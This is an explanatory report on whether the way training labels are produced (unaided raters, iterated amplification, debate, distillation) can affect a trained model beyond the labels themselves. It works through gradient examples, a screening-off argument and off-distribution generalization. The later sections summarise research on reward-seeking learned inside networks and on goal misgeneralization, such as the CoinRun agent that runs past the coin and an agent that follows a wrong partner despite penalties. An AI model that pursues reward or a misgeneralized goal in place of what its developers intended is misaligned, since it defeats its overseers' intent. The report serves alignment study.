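# Whether a trained model can depend on how its labels were produced, beyond the labels themselves

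## How training labels are made and what a model learns from them

In supervised learning, a model learns from examples, each an input paired with a label. The input may be a photograph and the label the word "cat", or the input a question and the label a written answer. The labels often come from a person working alone. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, have proposed more elaborate arrangements, such as having the person get help from AI systems before answering or listen to two AI systems argue. They hope that better supervision will produce safer models. But the training algorithm ordinarily receives only the inputs and the finished labels, which raises the question of whether the arrangement can affect the trained model other than by changing the labels.

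In this report, the *learner* is the model in training, together with its architecture, starting weights and training algorithm. A *label* is the target that training attaches to an input, such as a class, an answer, a longer text or a numerical score. The *labeler* is the person, model or combination of them that supplies the label. The *labeling procedure* includes the labeler and everything else that determines which inputs get labels and what those labels are. Two procedures can therefore differ even if they would give every input the same label, because one may skip inputs that the other labels.

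### A single training step

Suppose the learner has one adjustable number, a weight *w*, and predicts a taxi fare by multiplying the distance by *w*. The training set has one example, a ride of 2 kilometres (the input) that cost 6 euros (the label). The weight starts at 1, so the first prediction is 2 euros.

The *loss* measures how bad that prediction is. A common choice is the square of the gap between prediction and label, here (2*w* − 6)², which is 16 at the starting weight of 1. The *gradient* is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes, here 4(2*w* − 6), or −16 at the starting weight. The minus sign means that increasing the weight would lower the loss. The training algorithm multiplies the gradient by a small step size, say 0.1, and subtracts the result from the weight. The new weight is 1 + 1.6 = 2.6, the prediction rises to 5.2 euros, and the loss falls to 0.64. A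 second step takes the weight to 2.92, and further steps bring it arbitrarily close to 3.

The label enters this arithmetic only as the number 6. The gradient is −16 whether a clerk read the 6 off the meter or worked it out from a table of tariffs with a colleague's help.

Neural networks, the models behind current AI systems, follow the same routine with vastly more weights. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026), a set of introductory lecture notes, gives the example of sorting photographs of dogs (label 0) from photographs of cats (label 1). A colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels is a list of 30,000 numbers, and training adjusts the weights to map such lists to the right label. The notes cover the origin of the labels in a parenthesis, "we assume that the answer is given by someone", which is enough for most purposes in a textbook.

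A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to the answer in the training set. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025), a paper on this form of training, writes the loss as −log π(*y*\* | *x*), where *x* is the question, *y*\* the reference answer and π the model's probability. If training raises the probability of the reference answer from 0.2 to 0.9, the loss drops from about 1.6 to about 0.1. The formula contains the question, the answer and (inside π) the weights, but no term for the labeler.

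### Rewards in place of reference answers

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answer instead of learning from a reference answer. Its answer receives a score, called the *reward*, and training adjusts the weights to make high-reward answers more likely.

Supervised and reinforcement training update a model in similar ways. *On the Generalization of SFT* gives formulas for both. A supervised step moves the weights in the direction that raises log π(*y*\* | *x*), where *y*\* is the reference answer. A reinforcement step moves them in the direction that raises log π(*y* | *x*), where *y* is the model's own answer, and multiplies the size of the move by the reward. For example, if the right answer to a yes-or-no question is "no" and the model answers "yes" four times in five, a label of "no" pushes the weights towards "no" at every step. With a reward of 1 for "no" and 0 for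 "yes", four attempts in five change nothing, and the fifth gives the same push as the label. A reward carries less information than a reference answer because it scores only the answer the model tried. But it has the same role in the calculation, as the part that comes from the labeler.

A program can compute some rewards, for example by checking whether a piece of code passes its tests. Where no program can judge, developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) describes as the predominant way of aligning language models with what people want. Annotators compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. A separate model, the reward model, learns to predict these preferences, and its scores then serve as rewards for the learner. The annotators' choices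 are therefore labels for the reward model, whose scores are in turn labels for the learner. The learner never receives the annotators' choices directly.

### Pretraining and fine-tuning

Developers train a large language model in stages, starting with *pretraining*. The model learns to predict each next *token* (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text. The text itself supplies the labels, so nobody has to write them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, reports that pretraining uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has broad knowledge but is not specialised for any particular task.

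*Fine-tuning* starts from the base model's weights and trains them further on examples suited to a particular purpose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a general model trained further on a large collection of radiological images. Fine-tuning can use reference answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning, or it can use rewards. Most of the labeling procedures that alignment researchers design are used at this stage. By then, the model's weights already hold a great deal of information about the world, including about people and the sorts of answers they write.

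### One question, four labeling procedures

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plans for supervising very capable systems. It uses the example of an AI system that drafts legal contracts several thousand pages long. Suppose the label records whether a contract does what the client asked for, and one contract fails to because of a few lines deep in the text. The correct label is "no", and there are at least four ways to get it.

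A lawyer can read the contract unaided and write "no". This is the ordinary way of labeling, and it works as long as a person can do the task. With thousands of pages, even an expert would need so long that a single label would cost too much, as Shah and colleagues point out.

The person who writes the labels can also get help from the model being trained. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes a method called iterated amplification. The person splits a question into subquestions, such as "Does chapter 9 contradict chapter 4?", puts each one to a copy of the current model, and writes an answer after seeing the replies. The model trains on these answers, and the person then repeats the process with copies of the improved model.

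Another option is to have two models debate the answer. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this method. The models take turns making short statements for opposite answers, and one of them may well quote the offending lines. A judge then decides which model gave the most true and useful information. That decision determines the label and is also the reward used to train the debaters.

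Finally, the developer can have another model produce the labels. Training a model to imitate the outputs of a more powerful one is called *distillation*. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger model. A model can also replace the human rater in reinforcement learning, for instance by checking answers against a written list of rules.

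### Same labels, different procedures

All four procedures can produce the label "no". When they do, the learner gets the same contract with the same label, so the loss and gradient are the same. Christiano and colleagues say that in their own method the model learns from the human (H) with helpers "in the same way that it would traditionally learn from H alone". The learner trains on pairs of a question and a final answer. The subquestions and replies train a second model, which imitates the human's part to save human time. Christiano and colleagues discard the breakdown into subquestions after training, and they expect that the learner's final method will generally not mirror it.

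However, researchers put a lot of work into labeling procedures. Shah and colleagues' plan for addressing misaligned models starts with what they call amplified oversight, which aims for feedback as good as a person could give if they understood all of the AI system's reasons for an output and could reflect on it without limit. They survey candidate methods, including AI-written critiques, debate and several fixes to it, and iterated amplification and related methods. More recently, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) examines whether debate can lead human judges, and judges that are weaker models, to the truth despite their prior beliefs.

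Much of this effort is easy to explain, because a better procedure often gives different labels. A lawyer working alone may overlook the few bad lines and write "yes" where the lawyer with helpers writes "no". Different labels give different gradients, so it is unsurprising if the trained models differ too. Christiano and colleagues also consider tasks "beyond human scale", such as managing the security of a large computer network, for which an unaided person could supply no useful label.

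Suppose a developer has two groups of lawyers label the same 2,000 short contracts, one unaided and the other with AI help, and the groups agree on every contract. Is there any reason to prefer a model trained on the second set of labels? The simple argument against is that training is a calculation, and the same calculation on the same numbers gives the same result, though making this exact takes some assumptions about the learner and the data. People who favour amplification or debate sometimes talk as if the care that went into the labels would carry over to the model, but for that to happen, there has to be some way for that care to affect the model.

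### Inputs like those in training, and other inputs

The puzzle matters more for some inputs than for others. Developers usually hold back part of their labeled data as a test set because, as Hanada explains, a model could memorise its training examples, and perfect answers on those would not guarantee good answers on new data. But the test set comes from the same pool as the training examples, so good results on it are evidence only about new inputs of the same kind.

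Behavior *off-distribution* means behavior on inputs of a kind that training did not sample. In the taxi example, a ride of 2 kilometres for 6 euros fits both a tariff of 3 euros per kilometre and a tariff of 4 euros to start plus 1 euro per kilometre. For a ride of 10 kilometres, the first tariff gives 30 euros and the second gives 14, and the single training label does not determine which is correct. A learner with a single weight can express only the first tariff. If it also has a weight for the starting charge, it could learn either tariff, or one in between, depending on its starting weights and how its training algorithm changes them.

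The contracts raise the same problem with more at stake. A model trained on 2,000 short contracts may later be given one that is several thousand pages long, or one drafted to mislead the reader. Several rules fit the short contracts equally well, including "answer correctly" and "answer as a lawyer would after a quick read". These rules give different answers on the long contract and the deceptive one, where an unaided person is also least able to notice a wrong answer.

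Shah and colleagues distinguish two sources of misalignment. In the first, the training signal is flawed in a way the designers did not foresee. In the second, the model pursues an undesired goal in situations unlike those in training. They propose amplified oversight for the first and training on a wider range of inputs for the second. They note that even when the signal distinguishes good behavior from bad, a model may still behave poorly outside its training distribution. Under this division, a better labeling procedure does not guarantee better behavior off-distribution unless it also brings in new inputs. The hard part of the question is whether the procedure can still affect that behavior when the inputs and labels are held fixed.

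In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, amplification took about twice as much computation per question as training on ready-made correct answers, and with real people it would also take their time. If only the inputs and labels affect the trained model, a developer who has established that two procedures give the same labels on the same inputs can use the one that takes less computation and time and lose nothing, and an outside auditor can judge the training set without asking how it was made. If the procedure affects the model in some other way, the developer who makes that choice may end up with a less safe model, and comparing the two sets of labels would not reveal this.

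## The screening-off argument and its assumptions

To say exactly when the origin of the labels makes no difference, one has to list everything that goes into training. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008), an introduction to the mathematics of learning from data, defines a classification algorithm as a procedure that takes training data as input and outputs a classifier. Training a neural network needs two more ingredients, so the trained model is

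*M* = *A*(*D*, θ₀, *s*)

Here *D* is the dataset and θ₀ the starting weights. The random seed *s* is the number the software uses to generate its random choices, such as which example to use next. *A* is the training algorithm, including its settings (such as the step size) and its stopping rule. *M* is the complete set of final weights.

Write *P* for the labeling procedure. The argument has three premises:

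1. Training computes *M* from *D*, θ₀ and *s* alone.
2. The choice of *P* does not affect *A*, and θ₀ and *s* are statistically independent of *P* and *D*.
3. Two procedures produce the same *D*.

Training from the same starting weights with the same seed therefore gives the same *M* under both procedures. If the seed is random, each possible *M* is as likely under one procedure as under the other.

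Because *M* is the complete set of weights, the conclusion covers the model's behavior on every input, including off-distribution inputs. If a lone lawyer and a debate give identical labels to the 2,000 short contracts, the two resulting models will also give the same answer about a contract of several thousand pages outside the training data, though that answer may be wrong.

The argument seems to have no standard formulation and no recognised author, though its parts are all familiar from elsewhere.

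### From procedure to data to model

The premises describe a causal chain. The procedure determines the dataset, the dataset determines the gradients, and the gradients move the weights. No second path leads from the procedure to the weights without going through the dataset. In the notation of probability,

p(*M* | *D*, *P*) = p(*M* | *D*)

For someone who already knows the dataset, learning the procedure changes the probability of no outcome of training.

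The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* explains that, in Hans Reichenbach's terminology, *C* screens *A* off from *B* when *A* and *B* are independent given *C*. Reichenbach, a philosopher, was interested in common causes. A falling barometer and a storm tend to occur together because low air pressure causes both, but among days with the same air pressure, the barometer gives no further information about storms. The dataset lies between the procedure and the model instead of causing both, but the independence has the same form, so we can say that the dataset screens the procedure off from the model.

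Information theory has a matching theorem, the *data processing inequality*. For any chain of this kind,

I(*P*; *M*) ≤ I(*P*; *D*)

where I, the mutual information, measures how many bits one variable reveals about another on average. Suppose a developer tosses a fair coin to choose between two procedures. If both always produce the same dataset, then the dataset reveals nothing about the coin, and neither does the model. Now suppose that the second procedure produces a different dataset in one run out of a hundred. The dataset then reveals about 0.005 of the one bit in the coin toss. The model cannot reveal more than that, however many weights it has and however closely anyone examines them.

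### One gradient step with three labelers

For example, a tiny model might estimate whether a contract does what the client asked. It receives two numbers, the count of contradictory clauses (here 1) and the length in hundreds of pages (here 2). It multiplies each by a weight, adds the products to get *z*, and computes the probability of "yes" as *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). Both weights start at 0, so *p* is 0.5. The loss is again the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct answer, here 0.69. With *y* = 1 for "yes" and *y* = 0 for "no", the gradient of this loss is (*p* − *y*) times the two inputs.

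A person who reads the contract labels it 0, and so does the judge of a debate about it. A lookup table that someone filled in by tossing coins also has 0 for this contract. The gradient is 0.5 × (1, 2) = (0.5, 1) in all three cases. With a step size of 0.1, the weights become −0.05 and −0.1, the probability of "yes" falls to 0.44, and the loss falls to 0.58.

The next step starts from identical weights. If the next label is also identical, the next gradient is too, and the same reasoning applies at every later step until the labels first differ.

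The lookup table is a realistic case, even though it has no understanding of contracts. A developer can easily make one that matches the debates' labels by running the debates, writing down the verdicts and deleting the transcripts. Anyone who trains on a stored file of final labels is already training on such a table. Coin tosses would in practice never produce a matching table for a whole dataset, since the chance of matching 10,000 yes-or-no labels is 1 in 2^10,000.

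### A bound for datasets that nearly match

The argument also extends to two procedures that give similar, but not identical, distributions over datasets. The *total variation distance* between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. If the distributions over datasets are a distance δ apart, the distributions over trained models are at most δ apart.

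The proof is short. Choose any set of models, for example all those that would approve a certain deceptive contract. Given a particular dataset *d*, training produces a model in this set with some probability *q*(*d*), and by the first two premises *q*(*d*) does not depend on the procedure. The two procedures can differ only in how often they produce each dataset, with probabilities p₁(*d*) and p₂(*d*). The difference between their overall chances of producing a model in the set is therefore the sum, over all datasets, of

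[p₁(*d*) − p₂(*d*)] × *q*(*d*)

Since *q*(*d*) lies between 0 and 1, this sum is largest when *q*(*d*) is 1 wherever p₁ is greater than p₂ and 0 everywhere else, and it then equals δ.

Suppose δ is 0.01 and 3% of the models trained under one procedure would approve the deceptive contract. Then between 2% and 4% of those trained under the other would approve it. Someone who examines a model and guesses which procedure the coin toss selected can be right at most 50.5% of the time.

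The bound gives only a maximum. For example, a training algorithm that ignored its data and returned the starting weights would produce the same model no matter how much the datasets differed.

### How often two datasets match

The third premise is very hard to satisfy. Suppose two procedures disagree on 0.1% of labels, independently from one label to the next. On the 2,000 short contracts, they produce identical datasets with probability 0.999^2,000, or about 13.5%. With 10,000 labels, ten differ on average, and the probability of identical datasets falls to 0.999^10,000, or about 0.005%. For an even chance of matching on all 10,000, the procedures could disagree on at most about one label in 14,400.

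Written answers are even less likely to match. Even if two people writing 200-word answers chose the same word 99% of the time at each position, which is improbable, they would give identical answers to a question only about 13% of the time, and their answers would match across a whole dataset far less often. So the premise is realistic mainly for labels with few possible values, such as classes, scores and choices between two responses. A developer can also enforce it by discarding every input on which the procedures disagree, but the disagreements then determine which inputs the model trains on.

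The 0.005% is the chance that the datasets match, and δ depends on how the disagreements arise. Suppose the unaided lawyers always miss a kind of clause that occurs in 0.1% of contracts, and the lawyers with AI help always catch it. Any dataset that contains such a contract shows which group labeled it. Here δ is 1 − 0.999^10,000, more than 99.99%, and the bound allows the two sets of trained models to be almost completely different.

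Suppose instead that both groups make only random mistakes, and that each group has a 0.05% chance of mislabeling any given contract. They again disagree on about 0.1% of labels, and their datasets again almost never match. But δ is zero, because both groups are equally likely to produce any given dataset. Individual runs will differ, but over many runs the two groups' models will not tend to differ in quality or in any other way.

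Running the same procedure twice often gives two different datasets. *Statistical Learning Theory* uses the example of predicting a person's sex from their height, where the probability that someone 1.70 metres tall is male might be 0.6. Two people of that height, picked separately, would then get the same label only 52% of the time. A fair comparison of two procedures therefore needs several runs of each. With only one run of each, the difference between the two resulting models could be no larger than the difference between models from two runs of the same procedure.

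### What counts as the dataset

For the argument to work, *D* has to include everything that affects the loss, which is more than a list of contracts and verdicts.

The order of the examples can affect the trained model. Suppose the single-weight taxi model, with its starting weight of 1 and step size of 0.1, takes one step on the 2-kilometre ride and one on a new ride of 1 kilometre for 5 euros. The weight goes to 2.6 and then 3.08 if the 2-kilometre ride comes first, and to 1.8 and then 2.76 if it comes second. A labeling procedure can affect the order if, for instance, lawyers using AI finish the easy contracts first and training uses contracts as they come in. Randomly shuffling the examples removes this difference, at least on average over shuffles.

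Developers can also give some examples more weight than others. If they count debated labels double, the gradient in the contract example becomes (1, 2) instead of (0.5, 1).

In some methods the label is a probability. *Learning the Structure of Generative Models without Labeled Data* (2017) starts from *labeling functions*, rules of thumb that either label an example or abstain. The method estimates each rule's accuracy and how the rules depend on one another, then uses these estimates to compute a probability for each possible true label. A second model is trained to minimise the expected loss under those probabilities. In the contract example, a target probability of 0 for "yes" gives a gradient of (0.5, 1), whereas a target of 0.4 gives (0.1, 0.2). Both targets round to "no", but a target of 0 moves the weights five times as far. Two labeling procedures that give the same verdict on every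 example can therefore produce different models if they assign different probabilities.

Metadata, such as a tag that names the labeler, is also part of the input if the model reads it. None of these cases contradicts the argument, because in each one the two procedures produced different training data. But they do show that comparing the labels alone is not enough to establish the third premise.

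### An algorithm that fits the procedure

Developers sometimes consider where the labels came from when they choose an algorithm, and sometimes they should. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data by Identifying the Annotation Process* (2020) covers datasets in which only positive examples have labels. It treats whether an example received a label as a separate variable and builds a model of the annotation process into the learning method. It gives the case of mapping a species, where whether a place gets a record depends on both how habitable it is and how easily an expert can reach it.

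Suppose experts recorded an animal at 10 of 100 similar sites, and they never overlook it at a site they visit. If they visited all 100 sites, a reasonable estimate is that the animal lives at 10% of such sites. If they could reach only 20, the estimate should be 50%. The records are the same in both cases, but a developer who knows how many sites the experts visited will choose a different algorithm in each case and get a different model.

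This is a true exception to the idea that only the data matter, since the second premise fails while the third holds. Information about the procedure reaches the model because the developer writes it into *A*.

The choice of when to stop training can have the same effect, though less deliberately. A developer who trusts the labels more because they came from a debate may train for longer, and each extra step changes the weights.

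Developers also choose between finished models. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay from December 2025, notes that AI companies test models before deployment and change their training based on what they find. They use signals held out of training, such as evaluation results, techniques for examining a model's internals, or interactions with the model. Suppose two teams each train five models, using the same labels and the same five random seeds. One team asks unaided raters to pick the best model and the other uses debates. The teams may deploy different models even though their training labels were identical. The argument would still hold if *D* included the raters' verdicts and *A* included the final choice, but then the verdicts would have to match as well.

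### Seeds, starting weights and feedback

Two training runs with the same data, starting weights and seed may still produce slightly different models. Chips may add up long lists of numbers in a different order each time, and rounding makes the sum depend on the order. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the sixteenth decimal place, and such differences can grow over a long run. The claim about probabilities still holds if this noise is counted as part of *s* and does not depend on the labeling procedure.

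The starting weights must also not depend on the labeling procedure. If one developer's base model was already trained on transcripts of the debates, fine-tuning starts from a different θ₀, and the same final labels can produce a different model.

The argument also requires that the learner not influence its own labels. Suppose there are two equally likely starting models, X and Y. The first procedure always labels contract 1. The second labels contract 1 if the starting model is X and contract 2 if it is Y. If an observer sees a dataset containing only contract 1, the starting model could be either X or Y under the first procedure, but must be X under the second. Knowing the procedure therefore gives the observer information about the final model beyond what the dataset provides, so the equation p(*M* | *D*, *P*) = p(*M* | *D*) fails. It would hold again if the observer also knew the starting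 weights and the seed, because together with the dataset they determine the final model.

### Before and after the data exist

The question of whether the labeling procedure matters can mean two things. An auditor with a finished dataset may ask whether the model would be different if the same labels had come from somewhere else. Under the first two premises, it would not. A developer who has no labels yet may ask whether to pay for debates. That decision can make a large difference because it determines the dataset.

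Philosophers of causation make a similar distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Suppes' Motivation for the No-screening-off Condition* describes a theory, combining ideas from Reichenbach and Patrick Suppes, in which one event causes a later one if it makes the later one more probable and no earlier or simultaneous event screens it off. The barometer reading fails this test because the low air pressure that screens it off was already present. The choice of a labeling procedure can pass because the dataset that screens it off comes afterwards. The screening-off argument therefore allows the procedure to affect the model, but only through the data.

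The developer's position is also more uncertain than the auditor's, because a successful trial does not guarantee that the cheaper procedure will go on giving the same labels, even for contracts of the same kind. Suppose the two groups of lawyers agreed on all 2,000 short contracts. The third premise then holds exactly for a model trained on those contracts. But if the contracts were a random sample, there would still be about a 5% chance of perfect agreement with a true disagreement rate of 0.15%. With that disagreement rate, the groups would disagree on about 15 of the next 10,000 contracts.

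The auditor may have good reason to ask how the labels were produced. Although the dataset screens off the procedure from the model, the procedure is still evidence about whether the labels are correct. An auditor who cannot check a "no" label on a contract should trust it more if it came from a careful debate than if it came from a coin flip. The model is the same in either case, but the auditor has more reason to expect its answers to be correct if the labels came from debate.

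The equation also describes an ideal observer who can work out everything that follows from *D*. A real auditor cannot predict the result of training by reading 10,000 labels. If she learns that a five-line program produced them all, she knows that a short rule fits the data. She might not have noticed this otherwise, and it could improve her guess about what the model learned.

### Loss as a chisel

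In *Reward is not the optimization target*, the alignment researcher Alex Turner (2022) argues for a closely related view of reinforcement learning and suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater". In his example, a person trains an AI system by pressing a button when the system puts trash in a trash can. Turner argues that the reward only makes actions of that kind more likely in situations of that kind, and that the system need not come to want the reward itself.

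Turner extends this view to supervised training in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*. Loss and reward both supply a sequence of gradients, and each gradient changes how the model generalises. He compares the loss function to a chisel, which does not have to look like the statue it carves. Similarly, someone teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws, without caring about lifted paws for their own sake. The more common picture is that training optimises a network to get high reward. Turner reports that Rohin Shah likens this picture to Newtonian mechanics and the chisel picture to quantum mechanics, in that the chisel picture describes training more faithfully but is harder to reason with.

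Turner's view and the screening-off argument share the central claim that the training signal affects a model only through the updates. If a sensor pressed Turner's button at exactly the moments when a thoughtful person would have, the updates would be the same. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives a similar example of software that uses a reward in training and also writes a copy of it to a log file. An AI system that raised only the number in the log would gain no influence from training, because the update does not use that copy. A record of who produced a label is like the copy in the log, unless the training process reads it.

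Turner's main conclusion is that reinforcement learning will generally not produce systems that care primarily about reward. That does not follow from the screening-off argument, which is compatible with any motivation, provided that the same updates from the same starting point produce the same motivation.

The objections to Turner mostly concern this further claim. He limits the 2022 essay to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust the model's behavior directly from rewards without learning to predict the environment. *When is reward ever the optimization target?* argues that even such a method can produce a system that pursues reward. Suppose a trained model switches to another option after five failures. It may have learned to estimate the probability that its environment has changed, and to switch when switching would bring more reward. If so, training has built a reward-seeking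 algorithm inside the network, even though the training algorithm has no model of the environment. This is a serious problem for a general claim that reward cannot become the goal, but not for the screening-off argument, because the updates also produced the reward-seeking algorithm.

In *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner keeps his central claims but withdraws one of his earlier arguments for them. He had reasoned that a system early in reinforcement learning would not yet know about reward, so training could not strengthen a tendency to seek it. But he had overlooked that a language model at θ₀ already knows what reward is from pretraining. The same sequence of rewards can affect a model that has read a great deal about reward differently from one that has never encountered the concept.

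Turner thinks the hard part of alignment is predicting how outside signals, such as a reward for making people smile, turn into what a system cares about. The screening-off argument helps little with this. It implies that two models trained from the same start on identical datasets will generalise identically, but it gives no way to predict how either will handle a contract unlike any in its training set.

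## What a model does on inputs its labels do not cover

The labels are a good guide to the model's answers on contracts like those in the training set, but they are usually compatible with any answer on other contracts.

Suppose 20 yes-or-no facts, such as whether there is a termination clause, describe a contract completely. There are then 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible contracts. A lawyer labels 2,000 of them "yes" or "no". A rule that fits all her labels can give either answer on each of the other 1,046,576 contracts, so 2^1,046,576 rules fit. For any contract she did not label, exactly half of these rules answer "yes" and half answer "no". Philosophers use the term *underdetermination* for cases like this, where the evidence fits more than one theory.

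The trained model nevertheless gives an answer, because the learner has a tendency to settle on some functions rather than others that fit the same data equally well. This tendency is the *learner's prior*. The term comes from Bayesian statistics, where the point takes one line. If two rules *f* and *g* both fit the dataset *D* perfectly, *D* is equally probable under either, so

p(*f* | *D*) / p(*g* | *D*) = p(*f*) / p(*g*)

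In Bayesian updating, the labels rule out the rules that do not fit them and leave the relative odds of the remaining rules unchanged. Training a neural network is not Bayesian updating, but it also makes some of the remaining rules more likely than others for reasons other than the labels, and in a small enough model one can identify those reasons.

### A contract on which two rules disagree

Suppose a model receives two numbers for each contract. The number *a* is 1 if the contract has a bad clause, meaning one that contradicts the client's instructions, and −1 otherwise. The number *b* is 1 if the contract is longer than 20 pages and −1 otherwise. The label is 1 for a faulty contract and −1 for a sound one. By coincidence, every long contract in the training set has a bad clause and no short one does, so "look for bad clauses" and "count the pages" both fit every label. For a short contract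 with a bad clause (*a* = 1, *b* = −1), the first rule predicts 1 and the second predicts −1.

The model predicts *w*₁*a* + *w*₂*b* and trains with the squared loss from the taxi example. Any two weights that add up to 1 fit the training set perfectly. The prediction on the new contract is *w*₁ − *w*₂. Because *a* and *b* are equal throughout training, every gradient step changes both weights by the same amount, so this prediction stays the same as before training. Starting weights of 0.3 and −0.3 end up at 0.8 and 0.2, which gives 0.6, or "faulty". Starting weights of −0.3 and 0.3 end up at 0.2 and 0.8, which gives −0.6, or "sound".

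The prediction also depends on how the input is encoded. Suppose the developer records length as 3 or −3 instead of 1 or −1 and leaves the labels unchanged. The gradient for *w*₂ is now three times the gradient for *w*₁, so training that starts from zero ends with *w*₁ = 0.1 and *w*₂ = 0.3. The prediction now depends mostly on length, and for the new contract it is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. With the original encoding and the same start, it would have been 0.

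The lawyer wrote these labels by reading the clauses, and she would have called the new contract faulty. A colleague who judged contracts by their thickness would have written the same training labels but called the new contract sound.

### Identical data, different behavior

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), R. Thomas McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen found the same thing in a real language model. They fine-tuned Google's BERT 100 times on the same large set of sentence pairs to decide whether the first sentence of a pair implies the second. The runs differed only in the random seed, which set the order of the examples and the starting weights of the small output layer. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test.

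The 100 models were then tested on HANS, a set of sentence pairs on which crude shortcuts fail. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that relies on shared words gets this wrong because both sentences use the same words. On pairs with subject and object swapped in this way, the models' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. All of them were trained on the same annotators' labels, and the annotators presumably knew that swapping subject and object changes the meaning.

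BERT is small and old by current standards, but newer work finds the same kind of gap. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained hundreds or thousands of models (up to 4,200) on each of several benchmarks. All models for a benchmark had the same training data but differed in architecture, starting weights and training settings. One benchmark uses photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, with one camera location held out for testing. Across the models, accuracy at the familiar locations and accuracy at the new one had a correlation of 0.89. But for 1,000 of the new photographs, about 16% of them, the correlation was −0.77, meaning that models that did better at the familiar locations tended to do worse on these. These photographs included bobcats that were partly hidden or photographed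 in infrared, whereas the training photographs mostly showed bobcats in daylight.

On chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation was −0.60 over 55,000 images, more than three quarters of the total. Salaudeen and colleagues had searched for subsets with negative correlations, so finding some is less surprising. However, they measured the correlations on models not used in the search, and the same search found only a small subset with a weak negative correlation in a benchmark of drawings and paintings. Unlike McCoy and colleagues, they did not isolate the seed *s*. In the notation *M* = *A*(*D*, θ₀, *s*), they also varied *A* and θ₀ and kept *D* fixed.

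In *Beyond What Seems Necessary*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deliberately change the learner by letting it take more reasoning steps during training, while still giving it feedback only on its final answer. In their first puzzle, a model must learn a function that moves every number from 0 to *n* − 1 around a single cycle, with one number missing from the training data.

Suppose a learner must map each of the numbers 0, 1 and 2 to one of those numbers, and the training data contain only two labels, 1 for input 0 and 2 for input 1. A learner that can represent any function may answer 0, 1 or 2 for input 2, since all three fit the data. If the learner is restricted to functions that apply some single rule twice, only 0 fits, so the restriction determines the answer for 2 without a label. The rule that takes 0 to 2, 2 to 1 and 1 to 0 gives the right results when applied twice, and checking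 the possibilities by hand shows that no rule applied twice can send 0 to 1, 1 to 2, and 2 to either 1 or 2.

Xue and colleagues prove a general version. With 2,311 numbers, for example, the correct function is the only one that fits for at least three quarters of all repetition counts from 2,310 upwards. The "correct" function is the cycle they chose as the target. In the small puzzle, a labeler who meant 2 to become 1 would have supplied the same two labels, and the learner restricted to applying a function twice would still have answered 0.

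Their experiments support this. They trained transformers (the usual architecture of language models) that pass their input through the same layers repeatedly. As they increased the number of passes used in training, accuracy on familiar inputs levelled off after a few passes, while accuracy on unfamiliar inputs kept rising. They saw a similar pattern when they let language models reason at greater length during reinforcement learning on mathematics and tested them on other topics. The reinforcement learning result is weaker evidence here because the models produce the answers that get rewarded, so the training data change along with the reasoning length. Still, a developer can evidently influence which of several solutions that fit the labels a model learns, without changing the labels. Nobody has a general way to predict that solution from the dataset and the learner.

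Sometimes the learner's prior strongly favours the intended rule. In his dialogue *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* (2024), the blogger Zack Davis gives an example from modular arithmetic, the arithmetic of a clock face. A small transformer trained on some of the sums modulo a prime number also gets the remaining sums right. It places the numbers on a circle and computes the answer with trigonometry. A slightly different architecture also places them on a circle but finds the answer from the midpoint between the two numbers being added. Either network could have memorised the training sums and answered at random elsewhere. Davis's pessimistic character, Doomimir, replies that the success is "a fact about the training distribution, the test distribution, and the optimizer." He is right about those three factors, and they do not include the person or program that worked out the sums.

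### The coin at the end of the level

In reinforcement learning, the same ambiguity can cause *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for a goal other than the intended one. Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) with CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The researchers rewarded the agent for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end, dodging the obstacles as skilfully as before.

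"Get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in every training level. According to *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, placing the coin at random in a couple of percent of training episodes was enough to instil the intended behavior. In those episodes "go right" sometimes loses reward, so training can move the model away from it. This is consistent with the screening-off argument, because random placement changes the data. Widening the inputs in this way is an effective remedy where someone can do it.

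Doomimir asks whether anyone could have named the specific failure in advance. This is the harder part, because a developer can break a tie between two rules only by thinking of both or by happening to include an input on which they differ. A developer can easily think of the right-hand end of a level after seeing the failure.

Rohin Shah, Vikrant Varma and colleagues collected further cases in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) where the feedback in training was correct. In one, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order, and it learned to do so by following an expert that knew the order. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed the partner even though it collected penalties.

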